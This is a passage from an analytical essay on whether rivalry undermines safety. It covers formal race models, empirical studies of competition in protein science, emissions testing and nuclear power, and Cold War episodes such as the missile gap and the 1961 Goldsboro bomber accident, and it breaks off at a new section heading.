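If $\lambda$ is below this range, firms that start level at the threshold cannot keep pacing. Racing raises their speed by $1-g$, so it adds $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ to the growth of each firm's profits, which more than offsets the danger. Either firm can secure this result alone, because a firm that races from a tie can never fall behind. The only harm from a disaster in this calculation is lost profit, so a hazard low enough for both firms to prefer racing could still be far too high for everybody else.

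If $\lambda$ is above the range, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with a small lead at the threshold would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival never did. The hazard it would avoid is larger than the $(1-g)\alpha$ in profit growth it would give up.

Within the range, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In the paper's example, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, $g=0.5$ and the discount rate is 3, so the range runs from 0.5 to 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. If the firms start level, each gets 0.400 times its starting rate of profit when both pace and 0.345 times when both race, so both would gain by pacing. But if a firm with a slight lead slows down until a racing rival catches up, and then races too, it gets only 0.340 times, so it does better to race from the start. A firm that expects its rival to pace has no reason to race,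 so this is not a prisoner's dilemma.

Firms can pace themselves more easily when the technology is more dangerous, because they have more to lose. Faster safety research also helps, since firms that pace themselves then give up less growth, but it may not be enough by itself. If the danger rises slowly as firms move above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

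Restraint must also begin early. Technology already above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause. In the model, firms that have gone too far keep racing, because pausing would mean a long wait in which they still faced the danger and also lost growth.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

So far we have assumed that each firm sees everything the other does. But AI developers often have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore adds a lag $L$ between building a capability and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see it.

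The firms can support pacing if each threatens to race for ever once it sees the other break the agreement. If there is a lag $L$ before a breach is seen, a firm can race unnoticed for that long and build up a lead of $L(1-g)$. Its rival then races too, but never closes the gap because both are at top speed. A longer lag gives a cheat a larger lead, so if the hazard stays below the top of the range, pacing lasts only if $L$ is short enough. With the figures above and a constant hazard, the longest lag that pacing can survive is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Above the top of the range, pacing can survive any lag.

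The paper suggests that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance by embedding an evaluator from an outside body such as METR, which tests AI models. The case for doing so may be stronger than the paper suggests, because this version of its model assumes that a capability creates no danger until its release. An AI system could also cause harm inside the company developing it.

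Better monitoring doesn't always help, but it can prevent an endless race. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can never restart once they stop, where the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If news of a stop travels very slowly, both may race for ever, which makes disaster certain.

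Now suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, even two sensible firms race until disaster. When trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race for ever. A modest improvement in detection could then make matters worse by ruling out the early stop, because each firm would rather stop second and now risks little by carrying on until it sees its rival stop. The early stop becomes possible again only when detection is faster still.

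### Learning who is ahead

Seeing a rival slow down is different from learning how capable it is. In the Armstrong model, public knowledge of capabilities usually increases the risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that this result depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins.

They let luck play a part. Two states have scores $k_1$ and $k_2$, each equal to capability minus safety as before, and state 1 wins with probability

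$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}$$

The number $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. At $m=0$, a coin toss decides the winner, and as $m$ grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's. At $m=6$, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. When capabilities are revealed, states may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the first effect outweighs the second unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer when decisiveness ($m$) is below 6, and private knowledge is safer above that.

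Luck most affects the behavior of states that know they are level. They cut safety because a tiny advantage would decide the race, and that motive weakens quickly once luck can outweigh such an advantage. A weak state that can't see its rival expects to be well behind, so a little luck changes its calculation much less.

Their results become worse if the loser can also cause the disaster, for example because both states run risky tests. A state's own care then protects it less, so the state is less careful.

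Historical examples illustrate these effects but are weak tests of them. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and America hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 intercontinental missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them built after it learned the truth. The totals also reflect only how fast it built missiles, so they can't show whether it built them carefully.

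Their evidence on the stage of a race has a similar problem. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb would work, and the United States was spending heavily on the project. This fits the idea that states take more risk as a race becomes decisive, but it also fits the simpler explanation that both countries were by then at war with Germany.

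### When a laggard gambles

A state that knows it is behind may give up or take a desperate chance. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models this choice. Two states gradually learn about a technology, and each can see how much the other knows. At each step, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that masters the technology completely can win without risk.

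A laggard gambles on deploying its inferior technology if it badly wants to avoid losing and the technology has a decent chance of success. Helping it catch up then reduces the shared risk, because it can get the same power from a version it understands better. If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard's technology is too poor to win with, it waits. In that case, helping it catch up increases the risk, because it will deploy once it has caught up.

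In the later model, a close race can be safer than an unequal one because states can hold back in the hope of reaching a safe version first, and a state that is level has a better chance of getting there first than one that is behind. In the Armstrong model, teams have to choose at once, and equally capable teams take no precautions if they know they are level.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that making a technology safer can be self-defeating, because states may respond by using more dangerous versions of it, which economists call risk compensation. Suppose that one state is ahead, enmity is 0.3, and a state's most powerful version causes a disaster in 22 per cent of deployments. With the other figures from the working paper's example, both states can avoid that version, and the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4 per cent. If safety research cuts the 22 per cent to 16,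 both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage, and the chance of disaster rises to about 17 per cent. Cutting the risk per deployment further, to 5 per cent, would still leave the overall chance at about 5 per cent.

This effect depends on states having held back from using the dangerous technology. Bitter enemies are more likely to be using it already, in which case making it safer reduces the risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they can make a powerful weapon much safer, because a small improvement may only persuade governments to deploy it.

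### Inspection and exposure

Between armed states, observation can endanger the side that is observed, but the models of restraint assume that observation has no drawbacks. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this danger is the main obstacle to arms control.

In their model, one state could arm and another wants to be sure that it does not. Inspection has to be thorough enough that the first state would expect to be caught if it cheated. But inspectors also learn where bases are, how well defended they are and what else the state is hiding. If they learn too much, the inspecting state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. Let $\tau$ be the probability that inspection detects cheating. An agreement is possible only if

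$$\tau_{\min}\le\tau\le\tau_{\max}$$

where $\tau_{\min}$ is the least that deters cheating and $\tau_{\max}$ is the most that the inspected state can safely allow. If $\tau_{\min}$ is larger than $\tau_{\max}$, no level of inspection will do.

Without this trade-off, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. If inspectors could see every violation immediately and learned nothing else, a state that cheated would be no better off than with no agreement, because its rival would respond just as quickly. While both complied, they would save the cost of arming.

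The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors have to look for and what lies near it. Plants that produce the explosive material for nuclear weapons are large, few and hard to disguise. Turning that material into a weapon is a smaller job that could be done at many military bases, so banning this step would require much more intrusive inspection. States can sometimes avoid the problem by limiting things that the other side can count from outside, such as large warships. Iraq shows how dangerous the problem can be when it isn't avoided. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed that the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This obstruction sustained the suspicion that led to the 2003 invasion.

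AI companies have a similar problem, though they don't usually fear a physical attack by a competitor. An evaluator who can measure an unreleased model's abilities may also learn how the company achieved them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* leaves out this risk when it recommends shortening the lag.

### What must be visible, to whom and when?

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), the OpenAI researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five conditions that would help companies cooperate on safety: high trust, large shared gains from cooperation, small losses for a company whose rivals cheat, small gains from cheating, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. By cooperation they mean that each company keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, which it can do while still competing on everything else.

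In the formal models, companies need less trust in each other when cheating is detected quickly, because the cheat gains less and its victim loses less. Better detection doesn't always reduce the trust they need, however, because in *Racing to Ruin* it may tempt each firm to wait for the other.

Openness seems to have different effects in these models largely because rivals learn different things in each. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states learn how capable their rival is and then make one choice they cannot revise. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms see each other speed up or slow down and can respond. To restrain each other, rivals mainly need to know whether each is keeping to an agreed limit. They don't need to know each other's methods, or more about each other's capabilities than it takes to check that limit.

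Rivals do not have to inspect each other themselves. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain by being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the market make unsafe products costly for the companies that sell them. A regulator or evaluator could inspect each AI developer and tell its rivals only whether it had kept within the limit, which would reveal much less than inspection by a competitor. This would work only if every developer trusted the inspector to be competent, honest and discreet, and none of these models includes that condition.

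The inspector would also have to examine systems before release and report quickly enough that nobody could gain a lasting lead in secret. If only released products were checked, rivals would learn of each other's progress no sooner than before.

It is best to start early, while luck still matters a great deal. Publishing capabilities is then more likely to calm rivals than to alarm them, and firms have not yet gone so far past the safety threshold that they think they would lose too much by pausing. Late in a decisive race, telling rivals that they are close could lead them to cut corners unless a limit is already in force.

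However, a limit also creates a danger late in the race, because it tends to bring rivals level. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower catches up while the leader holds back, and the two then move along the threshold together. If such an agreement collapsed when a small advantage had become decisive and neither rival could safely wait, both would know that they were tied. The Armstrong model predicts that rivals in that position take no precautions. Inspection would therefore have to be most reliable late in the race, when developers have the most valuable secrets to protect.

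## Does competition lower safety where it has been measured?

The race models assume that precautions slow developers down and that winning matters, so the developers in them cut safety. Testing whether real people do the same requires comparing people or firms that face different amounts of competition but are otherwise alike. Nobody can arrange this comparison for nuclear weapons programmes, so the best measurements come from more ordinary settings where failures are common enough to count.

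### Playing against a rival

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned a race model into an online game in which paired participants each ran a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in each round, whatever the rival did.

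| Points for the player | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine. The player who had gone further then won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner or tied player could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was

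$$q=p_{\max}\,\frac{n_U}{T}$$

where $n_U$ is the number of times the player chose Unsafe, $T$ is the number of rounds and $p_{\max}$ was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Losers faced no setback.

A player can gain a lot by choosing Unsafe once, even when choosing it every round would be ruinous. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe expect only 6.8 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe once, against a rival who never does, wins the whole prize at a 10 per cent risk and expects about 99 points.

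Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but Unsafe made up about 56 per cent of choices in both groups. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice of gambles, to affect how often the player chose Unsafe. They found no significant relationship.

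They added the 10 per cent group later, after players' choices had differed from the original model's predictions. That group chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. However, 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The effect of the maximum risk was not statistically significant in regressions that allowed for such differences and for the pairing of players.

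The more striking results came from exploring the data afterwards. In regressions covering 338 participants, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant only when the regression included the player's opening choice. If a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. Even the effect of the rival's last choice was smaller, and just short of significance, in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance.

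This experiment does not measure the effect of competition, although people in the game may well have matched their rivals' recklessness. Every participant had one rival and played for the same prize. To measure the effect, researchers would have to let some people run the race alone or share the prize whoever won. The game also leaves out the harm that one competitor's risk-taking can do to others, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

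Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with language models as players and added races between three, four and five of them. The share of Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed among the seven models tested. The researchers do not claim to have isolated the effect of an extra competitor.

It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this separately and found that a model could recall the rules well but lose track of the race or miscalculate the expected payoffs. Giving models the correct arithmetic, or changing the labels for the two options, could change their later choices. A model that chooses Unsafe because it has miscalculated is not responding to competitive pressure, so these results are poor evidence about how companies behave.

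### Racing to publish

Scientists compete to publish first, and some face more competition than others. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive called the Protein Data Bank. A poor protein structure doesn't injure anyone, so this is evidence about care, not accidents. But the archive scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, and few fields have such an objective measure of careful work.

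Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures, each the first determined for its protein. They estimated a structure's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite it, using only facts available beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They counted a structure as part of a race if separate teams had worked on very similar proteins at the same time. They measured speed as the time between collecting the data and depositing the structure, and quality by combining three standard measures, including resolution, the fineness of detail in the data.

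Hill and Stein then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, from a base of about 6 per cent. Scientists finished these structures about two and a half months sooner, but the structures' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality gap remained when they compared different projects led by the same scientist, so it did not arise simply because careless scientists chose high-potential proteins.

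Important proteins might also be harder to study. But accounting for molecule size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the gap by only about a tenth. For a better test, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, whose mission is to map a wide range of proteins and make later discoveries easier. These groups have less reason to worry about rivals. Only 19 per cent of their structures appeared in journal papers, against 83 per cent of other scientists' structures.

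Quality fell by about 0.26 standard deviations between the 10th and 90th percentiles of potential in the structural-genomics groups, compared with about 0.65 for everyone else. If difficulty alone explained the decline in quality, it should have been equally steep in both. The difference, about 0.4, is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the damage from competition. That estimate would be too low if the structural-genomics groups also cared somewhat about being first, and too high if hidden difficulties increased more steeply with potential for the other scientists than for these groups.

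The most direct comparison was less favourable to Hill and Stein's argument. They found no significant difference in quality between structures that had been in a race and those that had not. They attribute this to noise in the measure of competition, since scientists hurry because of the rivals they fear, but the archive records only rivals who eventually deposited a structure. That is plausible, but it means their estimate depends on using a protein's importance as a proxy for the competition scientists expected.

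A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning how much competition participants expected. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine that they had preliminary results for a project. Those told there was a more than 90 per cent chance that a rival team was working on something very similar planned to finish in 11 months on average, compared with 17 months for those told the chance was below 10 per cent. Expecting a rival also lowered an index of planned quality checks, but by only 3.4 per cent. More substantial checks, such as repeating key experiments, fell by between 5 and 10 per cent.

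Results were similar in most of the other fields Hill and Stein surveyed, although fewer than a tenth of the scientists they contacted gave complete answers. The questions were also about an imaginary project, and respondents may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip checks. If their answers are accurate, competition shortens projects much more than it reduces the care scientists intend to take.

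Other scientists eventually close about three-quarters of the quality gap with later versions of the same structures, but the first improvement takes 3.1 years on average and usually requires a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

The low figure counts 18,963 repeats that met the paper's strictest definition of an improvement, at $80,000 each. The high figure counts all 54,816 repeats at $160,000 each, including many that did not improve on the original. Scientists must have made some of those for reasons other than an earlier team's haste, so the high figure is probably too high. Neither figure subtracts the benefit of having a rough structure sooner.

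### Competing for customers

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) describes a market in which careful firms lost customers, although careless firms might be expected to lose them. New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to carry them out at a fixed price, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can earn far more from servicing and repairs, and a driver whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A garage can help a faulty car pass by erasing the fault codes stored in the car's computer.

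The researchers examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. For each garage, they counted the competitors within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. 93 per cent of cars passed. Each additional competitor was associated with a rise of 0.07 percentage points in the pass rate, or about 0.09 after they adjusted for the area and the car's model, age and mileage. Either figure means roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

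Bennett and colleagues inferred cheating from these pass rates rather than observing it. After a mechanic erases the codes, a car's computer must repeat several self-checks. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two checks incomplete, but newer cars were allowed only one, which made it harder to pass a car by erasing its codes. Competition increased leniency more for the older cars, which supports the inference. It had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. New garages, which had few established customers, responded to competition with more leniency than older garages did.

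Another comparison, with garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, is less convincing. These garages had no customers to lose and, as expected, their pass rates did not rise when more garages were nearby. But the regression implies that the rates fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each nearby garage, a much larger change than the rise at public garages. City fleets may use their cars more heavily, or dense areas may differ in other ways that the regression does not control for.

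Nuclear power is a more reassuring case. After some American states restructured their electricity markets, utilities whose prices were regulated sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Catherine Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at reactors that were sold and reactors that were not. She found that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures.

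A plausible explanation is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. A regulated utility can often recover its costs through the prices it charges, but a company that sells power on the market bears more of the loss, so it has a strong reason to prevent the faults that stop a reactor. Competition may not explain all of the improvement. The sales also brought in new owners, who may have managed the reactors better, and the reactors sold were not a random sample.

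### Why the results differ

Under competition, information about a product's safety protects the public only when buyers want the safer product, which is more likely if they would be the victims. New York drivers could see which garages were lenient on emissions and took their business to those garages, because other people breathe most of the fumes. Electricity customers can't tell which reactor produced their power or how well its owner maintained it, yet safety did not deteriorate after the reactor sales.

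How much the operator loses from a failure seems to matter more than competition itself. A reactor's owner loses money with every unplanned shutdown. A garage loses nothing when a dirty car passes its emissions test, unless an auditor catches it, but it may lose a customer when the car fails. A scientist who publishes a poor structure first still gets much of the credit, and a later team has to repeat the work.

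Regulation can also limit how far competitors cut safety. American reactors remained subject to federal safety rules whoever owned them, so a new owner could not legally save money by going below the minimum. New York also regulated its garages. According to Bennett and colleagues, the regulator audited every garage at least once in 2010, carrying out nearly 7,000 audits in all, and it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. But the state relied on the garages to enforce its emissions standard and let drivers choose among them.

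The same problem could arise when outside evaluators check whether AI developers are keeping to an agreed limit. If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, and the evaluators compete for business, a strict one may lose work to a lenient one. A regulator could remove this incentive by assigning evaluators and paying them from a common fund.

These explanations fit the cases, but there are too few to test them. Biologists, garages and power companies differ in many other ways, and the researchers measured different things. The nuclear result also can't separate the market's influence from the regulator's, because federal rules applied to every reactor in the comparison.

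### From common failures to catastrophes

Hausman's finding provides little evidence about the chance of a meltdown because meltdowns, like nuclear wars, are too rare for us to detect a change in the risk from a short record. If 50 reactors ran for ten years after being sold, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident every year, doubling that chance would lower the probability of having no severe accidents in that time only from about 95 to about 90 per cent.

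Researchers have to study smaller failures instead of rare catastrophes, and these are a good guide only if both have the same causes. Poor maintenance can cause both a brief shutdown and a disaster. An owner that loses money whenever its reactor stops has a reason to maintain it well, but may also hesitate to shut it down to investigate an ambiguous warning. This incentive could reduce routine faults while increasing the risk of a catastrophe.

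The financial cost of an accident also deters a company less when the damage could exceed what the company owns, because it can't lose more than that. Safety then depends more on regulation, but regulators know less about what to require when a technology is new and has not yet caused a serious accident.

Hill and Stein expect results like those of their protein study only in fields where researchers agree on which projects are valuable, coming second carries a real penalty, and more time leads to better work. A race to develop a weapon or a powerful AI system could easily meet the first two conditions, but the third is less certain. Haste will probably reduce safety if safety depends on steady testing, but a few extra months may make little difference if it depends on an unpredictable breakthrough.

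Even where all three conditions hold, the study may be a poor guide to the size of the harm. Biologists could recover most of the lost quality by repeating an experiment, but a laboratory that loses control of a contagious pathogen may have no similar way to correct its mistake.

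## Did rivalry make nuclear weapons more dangerous?

The Cold War is the only nuclear rivalry of its scale, so historians have no similar cases to compare it with. They can still examine which risks governments took because they feared a rival, and whether the rival was doing what they feared. Two of the best-documented American efforts, the wartime bomb project and the missile build-up around 1960, began as races against opponents who were doing much less than Washington believed.

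### The race against Germany

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. Physicists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would turn the discovery into a bomb, and in August 1939 one of them, Leo Szilard, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter of warning to President Roosevelt. The American effort stayed small until 1942. That June, Arthur Compton warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs by 1943. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German physicists knew as much as he did.

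That same month, Hitler decided against a crash programme. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), his armaments chief and the physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons factories needed the materials and workers. The article accepts that American scientists were right to press ahead, given what they knew in 1942.

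The Allies learned only gradually that Germany would not get a bomb. British scientists knew this as early as the summer of 1943, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), although other accounts date British confidence to the end of that year. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely, but he would not consider the matter closed while reports of German uranium supplies remained unexplained. In November 1944, Allied scientists following the armies into Europe concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time.

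By then the project no longer depended on Germany. In *Rotblat Account*, the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing some forty years later and vouched only for the meaning, not the exact words. He left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, at the end of 1944. The most common reason his colleagues gave him for staying was that they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan or feared for their careers. Security officers forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving, so the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

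In July 1945, Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). Szilard wrote that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, but that Germany's defeat had averted this danger. The president did not see the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

Fear of Germany therefore explains why the project began and much of its early speed, but not why it continued. By 1944 the United States had an enormous organisation close to success, and its leaders had found other uses for the bomb.

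It is less clear whether the race increased the total danger. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the race led to nuclear weapons being developed sooner, and that the Soviet Union built its own bomb sooner because it could steal American secrets. A bomb invented in peacetime might never have destroyed a city, but it might also have arrived in the middle of the Cold War, with two hostile governments building it at once and nobody having seen what it did to people.

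### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead from Russia to America in about half an hour. The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957, and in February 1959 Khrushchev claimed that mass production had begun. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter (1975), compares the forecasts in an American intelligence estimate approved in February 1960 with the findings of later analysis.

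| | Actual number of Soviet launchers | Forecast by Air Force intelligence | Forecast by the intelligence agencies as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The Soviet Union's first ICBM was huge and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, so Soviet leaders chose to wait for a better missile instead of deploying it widely. The analysts had reasonably expected wide deployment because the Soviet Union kept testing the ICBM.

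Some evidence suggested that the Soviet Union had few operational missiles. By August 1959 it had made only 25 test flights, fewer than the 30 to 40 that a panel of American experts had expected. In 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could not confirm that any outside the test range were operational. CIA analysts estimated that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to hide. Air Force intelligence replied that the Americans were looking in the wrong places.

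Rivalry within the American government made it harder to agree on how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. In an August 1960 estimate, the Air Force, which flew the bombers and would get the new ICBMs, predicted 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, predicted 200. Parkinson and Potter note that the estimate's 36 dissenting footnotes supported the services' short-term interests. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, said in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force had misread the data without meaning to mislead anyone, and he may well be right, since people can sincerely believe what suits their employer.

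American spy planes might have settled the question of the missile gap sooner, but the flights stopped in May 1960 after the Soviet Union shot down a plane on its way to photograph suspected missile sites. A satellite returned the first usable satellite photographs that August. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that the gap was a hoax.

That September the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's text of *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Later analysis showed that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs in 1961. The often-repeated claim that the agencies themselves counted exactly four at the time comes from a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner. The agencies also estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers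 for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. Moscow had been building missiles quickly, but few of them could reach America.

The United States built most of its ICBMs after this correction, so the mistaken forecasts cannot explain the whole build-up. McNamara said in 1967 that his department had been guarding against what the Soviet Union could build, and would have needed a smaller arsenal if it had known Soviet plans.

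The Soviet force grew to between 205 and 235 launchers by mid-1964, according to a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian. Some of that growth would probably have happened without the American build-up. In 1961, American analysts already believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers, and Penkovsky had warned that many would come. The build-up may still have contributed, since the analysts judged in 1963 that Moscow was unwilling to accept inferiority.

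### Racing against a rival who is not racing

A government can have a reason to race even when it thinks its rival probably isn't racing. Let $p$ be the probability that the rival is racing, $L$ the loss from holding back if it is, and $C$ the cost of racing. The government races if

$$pL>C,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

If letting a rival win would be a hundred times as bad as racing, the government races whenever $p$ is above 1 per cent. Evidence that lowers $p$ from 50 to 5 per cent therefore doesn't change its decision. Groves was in roughly this position in 1944.

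Secrecy helps keep $p$ above the threshold, because a government that finds no missiles can't easily tell whether there are none or it has missed them. Bluffing has the same effect, as when Khrushchev sought the prestige of missiles he did not have. Once one side starts building in earnest, the other has good evidence of a race and raises its own estimate of $p$. Two governments can therefore both end up building when each would have preferred to hold back. The calculation also leaves out the danger to everybody else, unless the government chooses to count it in $C$.

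In the race models where information is dangerous, everyone is racing and the information is about who is ahead. Learning that a rival has no serious programme is different, because it can remove the reason to race.

However, governments can't assume that their fears are exaggerated. Houghton (2014) recounts in *(W)Archives* that American intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, and that Groves predicted it would take twenty years. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Wohlstetter (1974) found that after the missile gap, American defence secretaries tended to underestimate how large the Soviet missile and bomber forces would become.

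### Bombers in the air

Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, feared that a surprise attack would destroy them on the ground. If that were possible, the threat to retaliate would be empty. It therefore kept part of the force ready to take off at short notice and flew some nuclear-armed B-52 bombers around the clock (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

Readiness also affected the design of the bombs. In early weapons, the nuclear material stayed separate from the high explosives until the crew armed the bomb. From the late 1950s, designers sealed the two together. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that in 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion negligible, because detonating a weapon required four separate control mechanisms. It also describes a 1959 study in which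 Sandia, a laboratory that engineers American nuclear weapons, acknowledged that a weapon kept ready for use could not be absolutely safe and that safety was a matter of "playing percentages".

In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Three of the eight crew members died. On the first bomb, the force of the break-up pulled out safety pins that a crew member normally had to remove. The bomb's generator started, its parachute opened and its arming sequence began. It didn't detonate because the crew had left the arming switch on "safe".

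The second bomb fell without a working parachute, so its timer never activated the high-voltage battery. The impact with the ground turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the electrical contacts needed for a detonation.

Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, reviewed the accident eight years later. He concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe and that the bomb was not safe enough to fly on airborne alert, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*. The same kind of switch had failed in other incidents.

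One violent event can disable several controls at once. Jones found that three of the four safety devices on the Goldsboro bomb had failed. The Joint Chiefs' confidence in several separate controls would have been justified if the controls failed independently, because four controls that each failed in one crash out of ten would then all fail together in only one crash out of 10,000.

A mechanical failure brought the bomber down, but it was carrying the bombs because of the rivalry. The Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers at the time. It also had bombers and missile submarines, so the fear of attack had some basis, but according to the 1961 estimate, the ICBM force was only a limited threat to American nuclear forces.

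Speed and safety did not always conflict. In the Goldsboro accident, cords pulled out the safety pins. The head of Strategic Air Command had proposed removing such cords in 1959 because he thought another arrangement would work better in operations. After the accident, Sandia's analysts wanted them removed quickly for safety.

The Pentagon ended the armed flights in 1968, after B-52s carrying nuclear weapons had also crashed in Spain and Greenland. The Cold War lasted another two decades without them, so rivalry did not make this risk unavoidable. By 1968 the United States no longer needed the flights, because the same fear of a first strike that led to them had also led it to build forces that could survive one. McNamara (1963) had told America's allies that bases for strategic forces would increase tenfold between 1961 and 1967, that many would be protected against nuclear attack, and that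 missile submarines would be impossible to target.

### An attack that was not happening

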